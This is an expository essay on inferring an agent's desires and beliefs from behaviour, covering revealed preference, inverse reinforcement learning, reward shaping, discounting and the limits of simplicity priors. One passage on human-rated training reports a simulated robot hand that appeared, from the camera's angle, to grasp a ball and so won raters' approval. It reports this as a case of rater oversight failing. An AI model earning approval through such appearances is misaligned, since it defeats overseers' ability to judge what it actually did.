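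Different combinations of belief and desire can make the same action equally likely. Suppose the walk reduces Harold's reward by 1 unit, and he multiplies the value of the book by the probability that he can get it. If he values the book at 3 and thinks the library is as likely to be open as closed, the expected benefit is 1.5. If he values it at 30 and gives the library a 5 per cent chance of being open, the expected benefit is also 1.5. A noisily rational Harold is equally likely to set out in both cases, so we can't tell from his walk which case is true.

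In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Daniel Hausman makes it a central objection to revealed preference theory that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Romeo could have run away with Juliet, but he drinks poison because he thinks she is dead, not because he prefers death to life with her. Hausman concludes that economists can't define preference by choice alone. He adds that economists who study strategic situations need preferences among outcomes that nobody gets to choose between. For instance, a shopkeeper may keep her prices high because she expects her rival to match any cut. She would rather be the only one to cut prices than have things stay as they are, but she doesn't think she can choose that outcome.

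Davidson faced a similar problem in radical interpretation, the task of understanding a speaker when we start out knowing neither what her words mean nor what she believes. We may be able to tell that she holds a sentence true, but whether she does depends on both what it means and what she believes. Davidson's principle of charity is to assume, as far as possible, that she believes what we would believe in her place. We explain Harold's behaviour in roughly this way, since most of us would check that a library was open before crossing a campus for a book. The principle is less helpful with an AI system, whose beliefs about the world may be unlike ours.

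Davidson compared this task with a method for separating belief from desire that the philosopher Frank Ramsey devised in 1926. Suppose a woman prefers a cake to a biscuit. We offer her a gamble in which she gets the cake if a coin lands heads and the biscuit if it lands tails, and another with the prizes swapped. If she doesn't care how the coin lands apart from the prizes, and is indifferent between the gambles, she must think heads and tails equally likely, because otherwise she would want the cake on the likelier side. We can then use the coin in other gambles to compare how much more she values one prize than another, and use those values to measure her other beliefs.

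The method needs many carefully arranged choices from someone whose preferences are settled before the experiment begins. Davidson pointed out that this person must also understand the gambles as the experimenter does. Somebody has to describe the gambles to her, and the experimenter has to assume that she understands the words as intended and believes the offer will be honoured.

### Assuming one in order to find the other

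Researchers who have only a log of past behaviour can't offer Harold gambles. According to Rawat and Rust, behaviour alone does not determine both an agent's rewards and its beliefs, so researchers usually assume something about one to estimate the other. Economists most often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the real probabilities. The researcher can then estimate those probabilities from the log and use them as the agent's beliefs.

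Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it is easy to make without noticing. Some recent methods of inverse reinforcement learning are "model-free", meaning they work directly from recorded sequences of events without estimating the probabilities. Lee and colleagues (2026) used such a method to study how readers decide whether to go on to the next chapter of a serial. A reader's decision depends on how good she expects the next chapter to be, but nobody knows how to measure that expectation, so the study used the chapters that actually came next as a substitute. Rawat and Rust note that this still assumes rational expectations. If we applied the assumption to Harold, and the library never opened on Sundays, we would have to infer that he had some reason to visit a closed library, such as a love of walking.

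Researchers can also start from known rewards and infer beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied where professional tennis players aim their serves. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and used the serves to estimate how servers believe each direction affects their chances. They concluded that the players serve less well than they could because their beliefs are distorted. The assumption about rewards is much safer here than for most human activities. Even so, researchers using this method would mistake a player who was protecting a sore shoulder for one with false beliefs about serving.

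Rawat and Rust accept that predictions about new circumstances therefore depend on "hard-to-verify assumptions". They also cite cases in which such models predicted behaviour well, so the assumptions can be close enough to the truth to be useful. But good predictions don't show that a researcher has divided the explanation correctly between belief and desire, since both explanations of Harold's walk predict it.

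### The food trucks

People routinely infer what someone wants from how he moves, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum studied how they do it. They showed people animations of a hungry student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots, which might hold any two of three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican). In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to eat Korean food. Most of us would guess that he hoped to find the Mexican truck. He evidently prefers Korean food to Lebanese, but if Korean were his favourite, he could have eaten it without checking the other spot.

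Their model treats the student as an agent who sees only part of the campus, revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule when more of it comes into view, and then plans a route. Each step reduces his total reward by 1 unit, and eating at a truck gives him a reward between −20 and 100. For every combination of rewards and initial beliefs on a grid, the model calculates how probable his route would be if he were noisily rational. It then applies Bayes' rule to these probabilities to estimate jointly what he wanted and what he thought was behind the building.

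Baker and colleagues tested the model on 78 animations, which differed in the buildings, the trucks present, the student's starting point and his route. Seventeen people took part, and the researchers excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. After each animation, the participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the hidden spot held each possible truck or none. The researchers also tried two simpler models, one in which the student always knew where the trucks were and another in which he never changed his initial belief, whatever he saw. The full model matched the participants' ratings substantially better than either.

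*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), a fuller study, again compared the model with people's judgements. For the route just described, sixteen participants on average rated the absent Mexican truck as the student's favourite and thought he had probably expected to find it. The model's output matched both judgements. A rule that people want whatever they walk towards could hardly have produced this result, because the Mexican truck wasn't there to walk towards.

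In both studies, however, the researchers scored the model against what participants inferred the student wanted. They couldn't score it against what he did want, because he was a shape on a screen with no real preferences. In 2017 Baker and colleagues also chose the value of β that best fitted the participants' judgements. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people interpret behaviour but no evidence that they interpret it correctly, since a model that matched the participants perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes they shared. The task also made lunch the only thing the student could want, which excluded many explanations that would occur to us on a real campus, such as that he went round the building to stretch his legs or to see what a friend might like.

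Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians so that they could score inferences against known tastes and beliefs. The pedestrians visit 24 places, and each has fixed tastes and a fixed set of places that it wrongly believes are closed. A neural network learns to recover both from the routes, using the simulator's record of tastes and beliefs as labels. It infers a false belief mainly from the fact that a pedestrian has stopped going somewhere it used to go. This works because tastes in the simulation never change. A real person who stops going to a café may think it has closed, or she may no longer like the coffee. Doering and colleagues say that nobody has labels for real people's beliefs and desires, and they don't claim that behaviour alone would reveal them.

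### When uncertainty helps

Observers learned about the student's taste for Mexican food only because he could not see both parking spots from his office. If he had seen them, he would have gone straight to the Korean truck. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove that uncertainty can similarly help observers learn preferences from decisions between two options. No official would quarantine a traveller after a perfect test showed the traveller was healthy, so we learn nothing from that decision about how the official weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials with different priorities may decide differently.

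One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one. Let c, a number between 0 and 1, be the loss from treating somebody who isn't, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat somebody who is. The expected loss from treating is c(1 − q), and the expected loss from not treating is (1 − c)q. These are equal when q = c, so a doctor who minimises expected loss treats everyone for whom q is at least c. If she starts treating at a probability of 10 per cent, c is 0.1, and she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

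An observer can find c by looking for the probability at which the decision maker's choices change. The number of decisions needed is roughly proportional to 1/(pε), where ε is the error the observer will accept and p measures how many of the decision maker's cases fall near the threshold. If every case is clear-cut, p is zero and no number of decisions is enough. Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to some imperfect decision makers, such as a doctor who ignores part of the patient's record, but the result requires further conditions when the observer doesn't know which part is ignored.

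They assume throughout, however, that the doctor and the observer both know the true probabilities. Suppose the doctor starts treating patients when she thinks their chance of a heart attack is 30 per cent, but their true chance is 10 per cent. Her c is then 0.3, so she considers a missed heart attack only about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The observer, using the true probability, will still conclude that she considers it nine times as bad. Uncertainty makes her decisions more informative about her values only to somebody who knows what probabilities she assigned.

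### Raters who are wrong about what they saw

False beliefs cause the same trouble when people judge behaviour and a machine learns from their judgements. Developers of language models often train them on human ratings, which they use as evidence of what the raters value. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls a case that Amodei and colleagues reported in 2017, in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, and the raters approved. Their approval was good evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but the training treated it as evidence that they liked what the hand had actually done.

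Lang and Forré propose interpreting a rating as a judgement of what the rater believed had happened. In one of their examples, a rater judges four pieces of computer code, one of which works but has a security flaw that she misses. Suppose she gives one point for working code and would deduct five for a security flaw. Because she misses the flaw, she gives that piece one point. A learner that has full information about the code, and has inferred from the other pieces that working code earns one point, will wrongly infer that she doesn't mind security flaws.

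A learner that accounts for her missing the flaw will avoid this mistake, but it still can't determine how she values security flaws, because she has never knowingly rated one. Her ratings are even compatible with her liking them. Lang and Forré show that one more piece of code can fix this if it contains a flaw she notices. With the numbers above, she would rate it −4, and since working code adds one point, the flaw must subtract five. The learner can then recover her values even though she misjudged one of the five pieces.

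Lang and Forré's proof requires the learner to know exactly what the rater believed about each piece of code, which they admit is unrealistic. They work out when a less exact model of her beliefs would be enough, and tentatively propose building one from large AI models. But somebody would then have to check that model, and most of the evidence for it would be more of her behaviour.

### Preferences without minds

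Some economists think these difficulties don't concern them. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that economists should judge their models by the choices people make and leave the mental causes to psychologists. On this view, an economist who says shoppers prefer tea is making no claim about what happens in the shoppers' minds.

Hausman would reply that beliefs still matter, as they did with Romeo. Johanna Thoma answers him in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She concedes that economists have to take account of what people believe when they describe the options. Romeo believed he was choosing between poison and life without Juliet, so listing "life with Juliet" among his options describes his situation badly. But she argues that the concession is limited, because once an economist has described the options as the agent sees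 them, "preference" can still refer to a pattern of choice. The economist need not suppose that a separate mental state of preferring lies behind that pattern.

This is a reasonable defence of what many economists do. Someone forecasting tea sales may not need to know whether shoppers enjoy tea, serve it to guests or buy it out of habit, so long as the pattern continues. Dietrich and List's mentalism requires more than the forecast needs. But Thoma's concession means that the economist has to know something about the agent's mind before recording a choice. So even on this view, a hand moving towards a cup or a bottle of poison does not by itself show which option the agent took.

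The defence is also less useful to anyone who infers a person's preferences in order to act on their behalf. Friar Laurence, who had arranged for Juliet to seem dead, sent Romeo a letter explaining the plan, but it never arrived. The friar knew separately what Romeo wanted and what Romeo was about to believe, so he didn't need to observe any more of Romeo's choices to know that the news would have stopped him from killing himself.

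## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

Suppose an observer knows an agent's beliefs and options, how it discounts the future and how reliably it chooses, and has watched it long enough to know its whole policy. The observer still can't generally work out the agent's reward function, because other reward functions would have produced exactly the same policy. More data of the same kind won't help. Computer scientists say that the reward is not identifiable in such cases. Philosophers would call this underdetermination, where the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses.

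### Underdetermination in science

Duhem described one kind of underdetermination, in which a failed prediction counts against a group of assumptions without showing which of them to drop. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory and the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory, assumed there was another planet, and calculated where it must be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, but nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit by replacing Newton's theory. Nothing in the two failed predictions showed that they needed different treatment. W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point beyond physics in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that we can keep any belief if we change enough of the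 others, and that even the laws of logic are open to revision.

Fixing the choice model in advance leaves the observer much less room for this sort of manoeuvre. But evidence can also fail to decide between complete theories that both fit it. Bas van Fraassen gives an example in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed that the centre of the solar system is at rest in absolute space. Someone else could accept all his laws but say that the centre is drifting at a constant speed, and no measurement of how bodies move relative to each other would show who was right.

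Some philosophers have claimed that every theory has rivals like this. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991) that nobody had shown this, and that anyone who says a theory has such rivals should produce them. They added that two theories that agree about everything we can observe today may disagree once we have better instruments or background knowledge. Kyle Stanford agreed that invented rivals, such as a demon who fakes all the evidence, raise only the old problem of scepticism. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) he argued that the serious worry comes from the history of science, in which scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported just as well.

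Anyone who says that behaviour underdetermines goals should give other goals that would explain the same behaviour. This is easy for reward functions, and mathematicians have proved exactly how many such alternatives there are.

### Indifference and units

If an agent always chooses an action with the highest Q-value and its reward is zero everywhere, all its actions are equally good. The zero reward therefore fits every policy, and Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no further observation can exclude it. An agent with zero reward is indifferent, but it might happen to behave exactly like one that wants something, so a method that always recognised indifferent agents would have to misjudge some agents that do want something.

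Another reward that always fits gives the agent 1 for whatever it does in each state and 0 for anything else. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses a family of rewards that includes this one to show how little optimal behaviour reveals. Under this reward, a woman who walks to a café wants only to do what she does. Like Adler's explanations of the children of Vienna, this account could be made to fit any behaviour, so it explains little about why she walked there.

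Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. So does adding the same number to every reward, provided the agent's actions can't change how long the task lasts. Amin and Singh give an example with four states whose rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns these into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an optimal agent will behave the same way with either set of rewards in any environment.

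Assuming noisy rationality rules out some of these possibilities. An indifferent agent would choose at random, so a woman who takes tea 95 per cent of the time isn't indifferent. Doubling her rewards has the same effect on her choices as doubling β, so an observer who knows β can work out the scale of her rewards. Adding a constant to all her rewards still doesn't change her choices.

### The walk to the café

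A more troublesome change is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward R with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it enters.

Suppose a woman can be at home, on the street or in a café. At home and on the street, she can stay or move to a neighbouring place. Entering the café gives her a reward of 1 and ends the walk, and everything else gives her 0. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 on the street and 0 elsewhere.

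| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Home to street | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay on the street | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Street to home | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Street to café | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |

The woman walks to the café under both rewards, though anyone reading the right-hand column would say that she loves getting out of the house and can't stand the café. Starting from home, the walk is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 under the shaped one. Once she is on the street, the shaped reward for entering the café is −9, but staying outside for ever would give her −1 at every step, which comes to −10 after discounting, and going home and staying there would also give her −10. She can't gain by walking in and out of her front door either, because the 10 she loses by going back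 in is discounted by one step and cancels the 9 she gains by going out.

This works for any Φ. Along a route through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms are

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

When the shaping rewards are summed, every term after −Φ(s₀) cancels. The agent is already in s₀ when it chooses, so shaping changes the value of every available plan by the same amount and can't affect which plan is best.

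The same is true if she is noisily rational. Shaping lowers Q by Φ(s) for every action in state s, which multiplies each weight exp(βQ) by the same factor, and the factor cancels when we convert the weights to probabilities. If β = 3 and she is on the street, she enters the café with probability 0.43, waits with probability 0.32 and goes home with probability 0.25 under both rewards, so an observer could not tell which reward is hers from any number of her choices.

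### Enjoyment now or benefits later

Cao and colleagues worked out every reward that fits a given noisily rational policy. In their version of the choice model, the agent values some randomness in its choices as well as the reward, and the reward depends only on the state and the action. They prove that we can choose any number v(s) for how good it is to be in each state, and exactly one reward will then produce the observed policy:

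R(s,a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here E[v(s′)] is the average value of v in the next state. The result also follows from counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. The observer can therefore choose n numbers freely, one for each state. Kang traces the same result in economics to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, and notes that shaping is the only ambiguity left in this model.

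For the woman who avoids evening coffee, the coffee was worth 1 and the bad night that followed −2. If we shape her reward by setting the free numbers Φ to −2 on the bad night and 0 elsewhere, we get a second woman, who dislikes drinking coffee by 0.8 and doesn't mind lying awake. Both women choose tea equally often. An observer can learn from behaviour how good an action is overall, compared with the alternatives, but has to decide how much of that is immediate enjoyment and how much is what comes later.

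We could even set v to zero everywhere. The agent then never needs to think ahead, because the more it enjoys an action, the more often it tends to take it. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume an agent like this.

### Which differences matter

Any of these rewards is good enough for predicting the woman's evening drinks or imitating her. It can matter which reward is hers only if her circumstances change.

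If both women are offered decaffeinated coffee that tastes just like the ordinary kind, the one who was worried about her sleep will now prefer coffee, and the one who disliked drinking it will still prefer tea. This prediction assumes that the −0.8 applies to drinking coffee, whatever happens afterwards. If it applies to drinking coffee and then having a bad night, as the formula for shaping allows, decaffeinated coffee doesn't incur the penalty and the two women make the same choice again. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. A new environment can therefore separate shaped rewards only if we assume that rewards depend on the state and action alone, as Cao and colleagues do.

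Changing the discount factor distinguishes the two rewards without that assumption. Suppose the woman who walks to the café becomes slightly less patient, so that γ falls from 0.9 to 0.88. With the original reward, she still goes to the café. With the shaped reward, the total discounted penalty for waiting on the street for ever is now 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3. This is less than the penalty of 9 for going in, so she leaves home and then stands outside indefinitely.

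Amin and Singh separate harmless from harmful ambiguity by asking whether two rewards would lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. If so, as with a change of units, they treat the rewards as two descriptions of the same incentives. If the rewards agree only in the environments observed so far, a new environment could tell them apart. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square marked x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that it sometimes passes on the way. Moving the walls can settle this. If x is now at least eleven steps away and y at most four, an agent that goes to y must value it.

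Economists often deal with the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In the standard example of a firm deciding when to replace its bus engines, the economist specifies the cost of a replacement in advance. Kang proves that fixing one action's rewards determines all the others, and calls this a normalisation because it doesn't limit which policies the model can describe. But it can still lead to wrong predictions. In the café example, assuming that staying put is always worth 0 excludes the shaped reward, which subtracts 1 for waiting on the street, and leaves only the original. If the woman really hates standing on the street, we have excluded her actual reward, and we will be wrong about what she does when she becomes less patient.

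The same choice affects anyone who wants to learn from drivers on a test track and apply the result on city streets. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this kind of transfer and tests it in a simulator of sepsis treatment. The method reduces the harm from statistical errors in the first environment, but it starts by setting the average reward in each state under some chosen policy, and the data can't show whether those averages are right.

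### Watching the agent somewhere else

A better remedy is to observe the agent in several environments, since a reward that fits its behaviour in one may not fit in another. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can rearrange the world at will. The experimenter gives the agent direct choices between pairs of states to find the states it values most and least. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. This is close to Ramsey's method for measuring desires with gambles. It needs few environments, because each one can contain a separate test for every state. For a thousand states, about 27 environments would be enough to find every reward to within a hundredth of the gap between the best and worst.

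Amin and Singh accept that no experimenter has this much control. They also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square is worth 10 to a simulated agent, five are worth 1, and the rest are worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and method for estimating the values misjudged at least one square by more than 5. They recommend choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

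In a later paper with Nan Jiang, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they applied the idea to learning rewards that generalise to new tasks. They note that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human can help a robot learn the reward, still leaves the reward ambiguous because it uses only one environment.

Cao and colleagues prove that if two noisily rational agents have the same reward but different discount factors or sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains exactly what "sufficiently different" means in terms of shaping. The environments are too similar if shaping the reward with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same new reward, because that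 reward would also fit everything the observer has seen. Such a reward always exists if the agents' actions never affect what happens next, because the observer then can't learn from their choices which states they prefer.

In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) extend the analysis to three agents, and also consider two agents in the same environment who differ only in their discount factors. In the café example, if two noisily rational people had the same tastes, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.88, the probabilities of their moves would rule out every Φ except a constant. But it would be hard to find two such people and to know in advance how patient each of them is.

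A deadline can sometimes take the place of a second environment. A person has less future to consider with five minutes left than with an hour left, so her choices at different times help an observer separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues (2021), prove that the observer can determine her rewards from these choices, up to a constant, if her tastes don't change as the deadline approaches, the observer knows how much she values where she ends up, and her actions give her enough control over how long she spends in each state.

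These theorems assume exact knowledge of each policy. If the two environments are nearly alike, a small error in estimating the policies can cause a large error in the reward. There may also be no reward that fits both policies, perhaps because the agents have different tastes or one discount factor is wrong. Like Le Verrier, the observer then has to work out which assumption is wrong.

### Choosing where to watch

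Human demonstrations are expensive, so it makes sense to choose carefully which environments to observe them in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose observing an expert in each available environment in turn until the observer has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picking the environment that would add the most information where the estimate is weakest. They measure success by how much of her own reward the expert would lose if she followed the best policy for the inferred reward.

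They prove that in the available environments the worst such loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In other environments, the loss also depends on features of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. If a wall always cuts the expert off from one corner of a maze, no number of demonstrations will show how much she values that corner. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also prove that errors can shrink quickly as demonstrations accumulate, but their measure of error does not count differences in reward that don't affect behaviour.

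In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of a hundred mazes in which a simulated expert sought three goals. Their method, which actively chose mazes from the start, did as well after 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. The expert moved through these at random, which showed that it was indifferent between all the squares it could reach.

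Another experiment used ten training environments that differed to varying degrees, then a thousand new ones for testing. After a hundred demonstrations, the worst loss was 0.13 when the observer actively chose among the environments and 0.20 when it took them in turn. Observers that used only one environment had a loss of 0.24 if they inferred a reward and 0.20 if they copied the expert's behaviour. Inferring a goal from one environment therefore did slightly worse than copying, although it is supposed to do better when circumstances change.

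The simulated expert had the same reward everywhere, and the observer knew β. Inferring a person's rewards is harder. Sen's guest, who leaves the last apple out of politeness, might take it if he were alone, and an observer who assumed that both choices reflected one fixed reward for apples would be confused. A program can be tested in thousands of environments more easily than a person can, but there are still limits to predicting what it will do in the next one.

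### The gym membership

All these remedies assume that the agent discounts exponentially, so that a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Many behavioural scientists think hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Suppose k is 1, and buying the membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

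Skalse and Abate describe three ways someone might deal with this. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she won't exercise, so she doesn't buy it.

Someone who discounts in the same way as the sophisticated person, but gets no benefit from exercise and mildly dislikes it, at −1, would make the same choices with the same probabilities, even if both people's choices are noisy. If she had a membership, exercise would be worth −1 to her too. She also foresees that she wouldn't use a membership, so buying one is again worth −1. But a friend who plans on their behalf and discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would value joining and exercising at −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9 for the would-be athlete and −1.9 for the other person. The friend should sign up only the would-be athlete, but can't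 tell from their behaviour which person that is.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is very common. In tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps and give the agent some influence over where it goes, whatever the agent's real reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. When k is 1, the only possible exception is γ = 0.5, which gives the next step the same weight as the hyperbolic discounter does, and in some environments the problem occurs even then. It can also occur with exponential discounters, because it comes from planning with a different discount function from the agent's, as happened when γ fell to 0.88 in the café example. But an observer can plan for an exponential discounter using the agent's own γ, whereas no value of γ matches a hyperbolic discounter over every delay.

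Skalse and Abate conclude that observing behaviour may not be enough to learn what such people prefer. But their theorems are about behaviour in a single environment, and a different environment can separate the two people at the gym. Suppose both are offered a contract that commits them to exercise if they join. At the moment of signing, it is worth 1 to the would-be athlete and −1.5 to the other person, so only the athlete is likely to sign. An observer can infer from her signature what she wants for herself before she joins, but only if they know that she discounts hyperbolically and foresees her own changes of mind. To conclude that this is what she really wants, and that going home would be a lapse, the observer also has to make a normative assumption about which of her conflicting preferences should count.

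## What changes when the agent's rationality is unknown

Most of the results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions, for instance by noisy rationality with a known β, but nobody knows this about real people. A woman who drinks tea every evening may be getting what she wants, but she may also have misjudged what she would enjoy, or be drinking it out of habit. An observer who doesn't know how well she chooses has to infer both that and her goals from the same behaviour.

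### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in a very general form. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, their term for a choice model. The planner is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all her skills, habits and biases. If π is her actual policy, the pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour when

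p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. The observer can then predict what the agent will do in every situation and has nothing left to learn by watching her.

Even so, every reward function is compatible with her behaviour, including one on which she loves being stung by wasps. One possible planner ignores the reward function it is given and always returns the policy she actually follows. Pairing that planner with the love of wasp stings reproduces her behaviour, and so does pairing it with any other reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. They compare the result with David Hume's argument that facts about what is never establish, by themselves, what ought to be.

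Even with Bayes' rule, the observer needs a prior over the agent's possible planners before her behaviour can count for or against any reward. This is because the probability of her behaviour given a reward is an average over all the planners she might have, weighted by how probable each one is.

In the café example, observers could rule out some rewards by watching the woman in a new environment or with a different discount factor, because they knew how she chose. If they don't know how she chooses, a new environment only gives them more behaviour to explain, and every reward can still be paired with a planner that produces all of it.

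### Three accounts of a tea drinker

Hardly anyone would take the wasps seriously. But Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three much simpler pairs that fit any policy. For a woman who always chooses tea over coffee, they look like this:

| Account | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants tea and gets it | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward |
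| She dislikes tea and always chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward |
| She has no preference and acts by reflex | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |

The first account sounds like common sense for a single drink. Applied to her whole life, it gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does, so she must have wanted to miss her train on Monday and to lock herself out on Tuesday. Armstrong and Mindermann call all three pairs degenerate. She never makes a mistake if she wants whatever she does, always makes one if she always chooses badly, and cannot make one if she has no preferences. Most of us would say that she usually gets what she wants but sometimes doesn't, and we would have some idea of when she didn't.

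### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a machine has to serve this woman tea or coffee and knows only that one is worth 1 to her and the other −1. If it always serves tea and she wants coffee, she gets −1 instead of 1, a regret of 2, which is the largest possible. If it tosses a coin to choose, she gets 0 on average, so the regret is 1 whichever drink she wants. No other way of choosing has a smaller regret in the worst case.

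Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) that generalises this. Whatever policy a machine follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret for some reward function. We can see why by comparing a reward R with its opposite, −R. A policy's score on −R is the negative of its score on R, so its regrets on the two rewards add up to the gap between the best and worst possible scores on R. At least one regret must therefore be at least half that gap.

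This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't give its probability. Someone who is confident that people don't generally hate what they choose will expect much less regret from serving tea. But that confidence can't come from the woman's behaviour alone, which fits both possibilities.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, a policy known as Occam's razor. It seems promising here because the hypothesis that a woman hates tea but always picks it sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the hypothesis. Under the usual prior based on this measure, each additional bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability.

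The degenerate pairs do very well by this standard, because they are about as short as any compatible pair can be. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward recovers the policy and takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A few lines of code are also enough to turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. To build the reflex planner, for example, a programmer only has to add an instruction to the policy to ignore the reward. A sensible account of the woman can therefore be only slightly shorter than the degenerate pairs, if it is shorter at all.

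Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible account to be more complex than its rivals, because specifying which of her actions are mistakes, and how bad they are, takes a lot of information. They mention an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's mistakes would have to give the size of this effect for that person and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

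Much of this information doesn't seem to be in the policy, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about what was a mistake. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

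We also can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the exact opposite. If we take a sensible account of the woman, reverse every reward, and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel. The new account predicts the same behaviour, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

Only part of this argument has been proved. The results about degenerate and reversed pairs are theorems for programming languages in which the necessary operations are short. But in some languages "0" stands for the sensible account and every other account is enormously long, and researchers have not agreed on a definition that would exclude these languages. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex. To prove this, they would need a formal definition of "sensible", which they say would probably already solve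 the problem. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture, because simplicity can't pick out the sensible account even if the other accounts are only equally simple.

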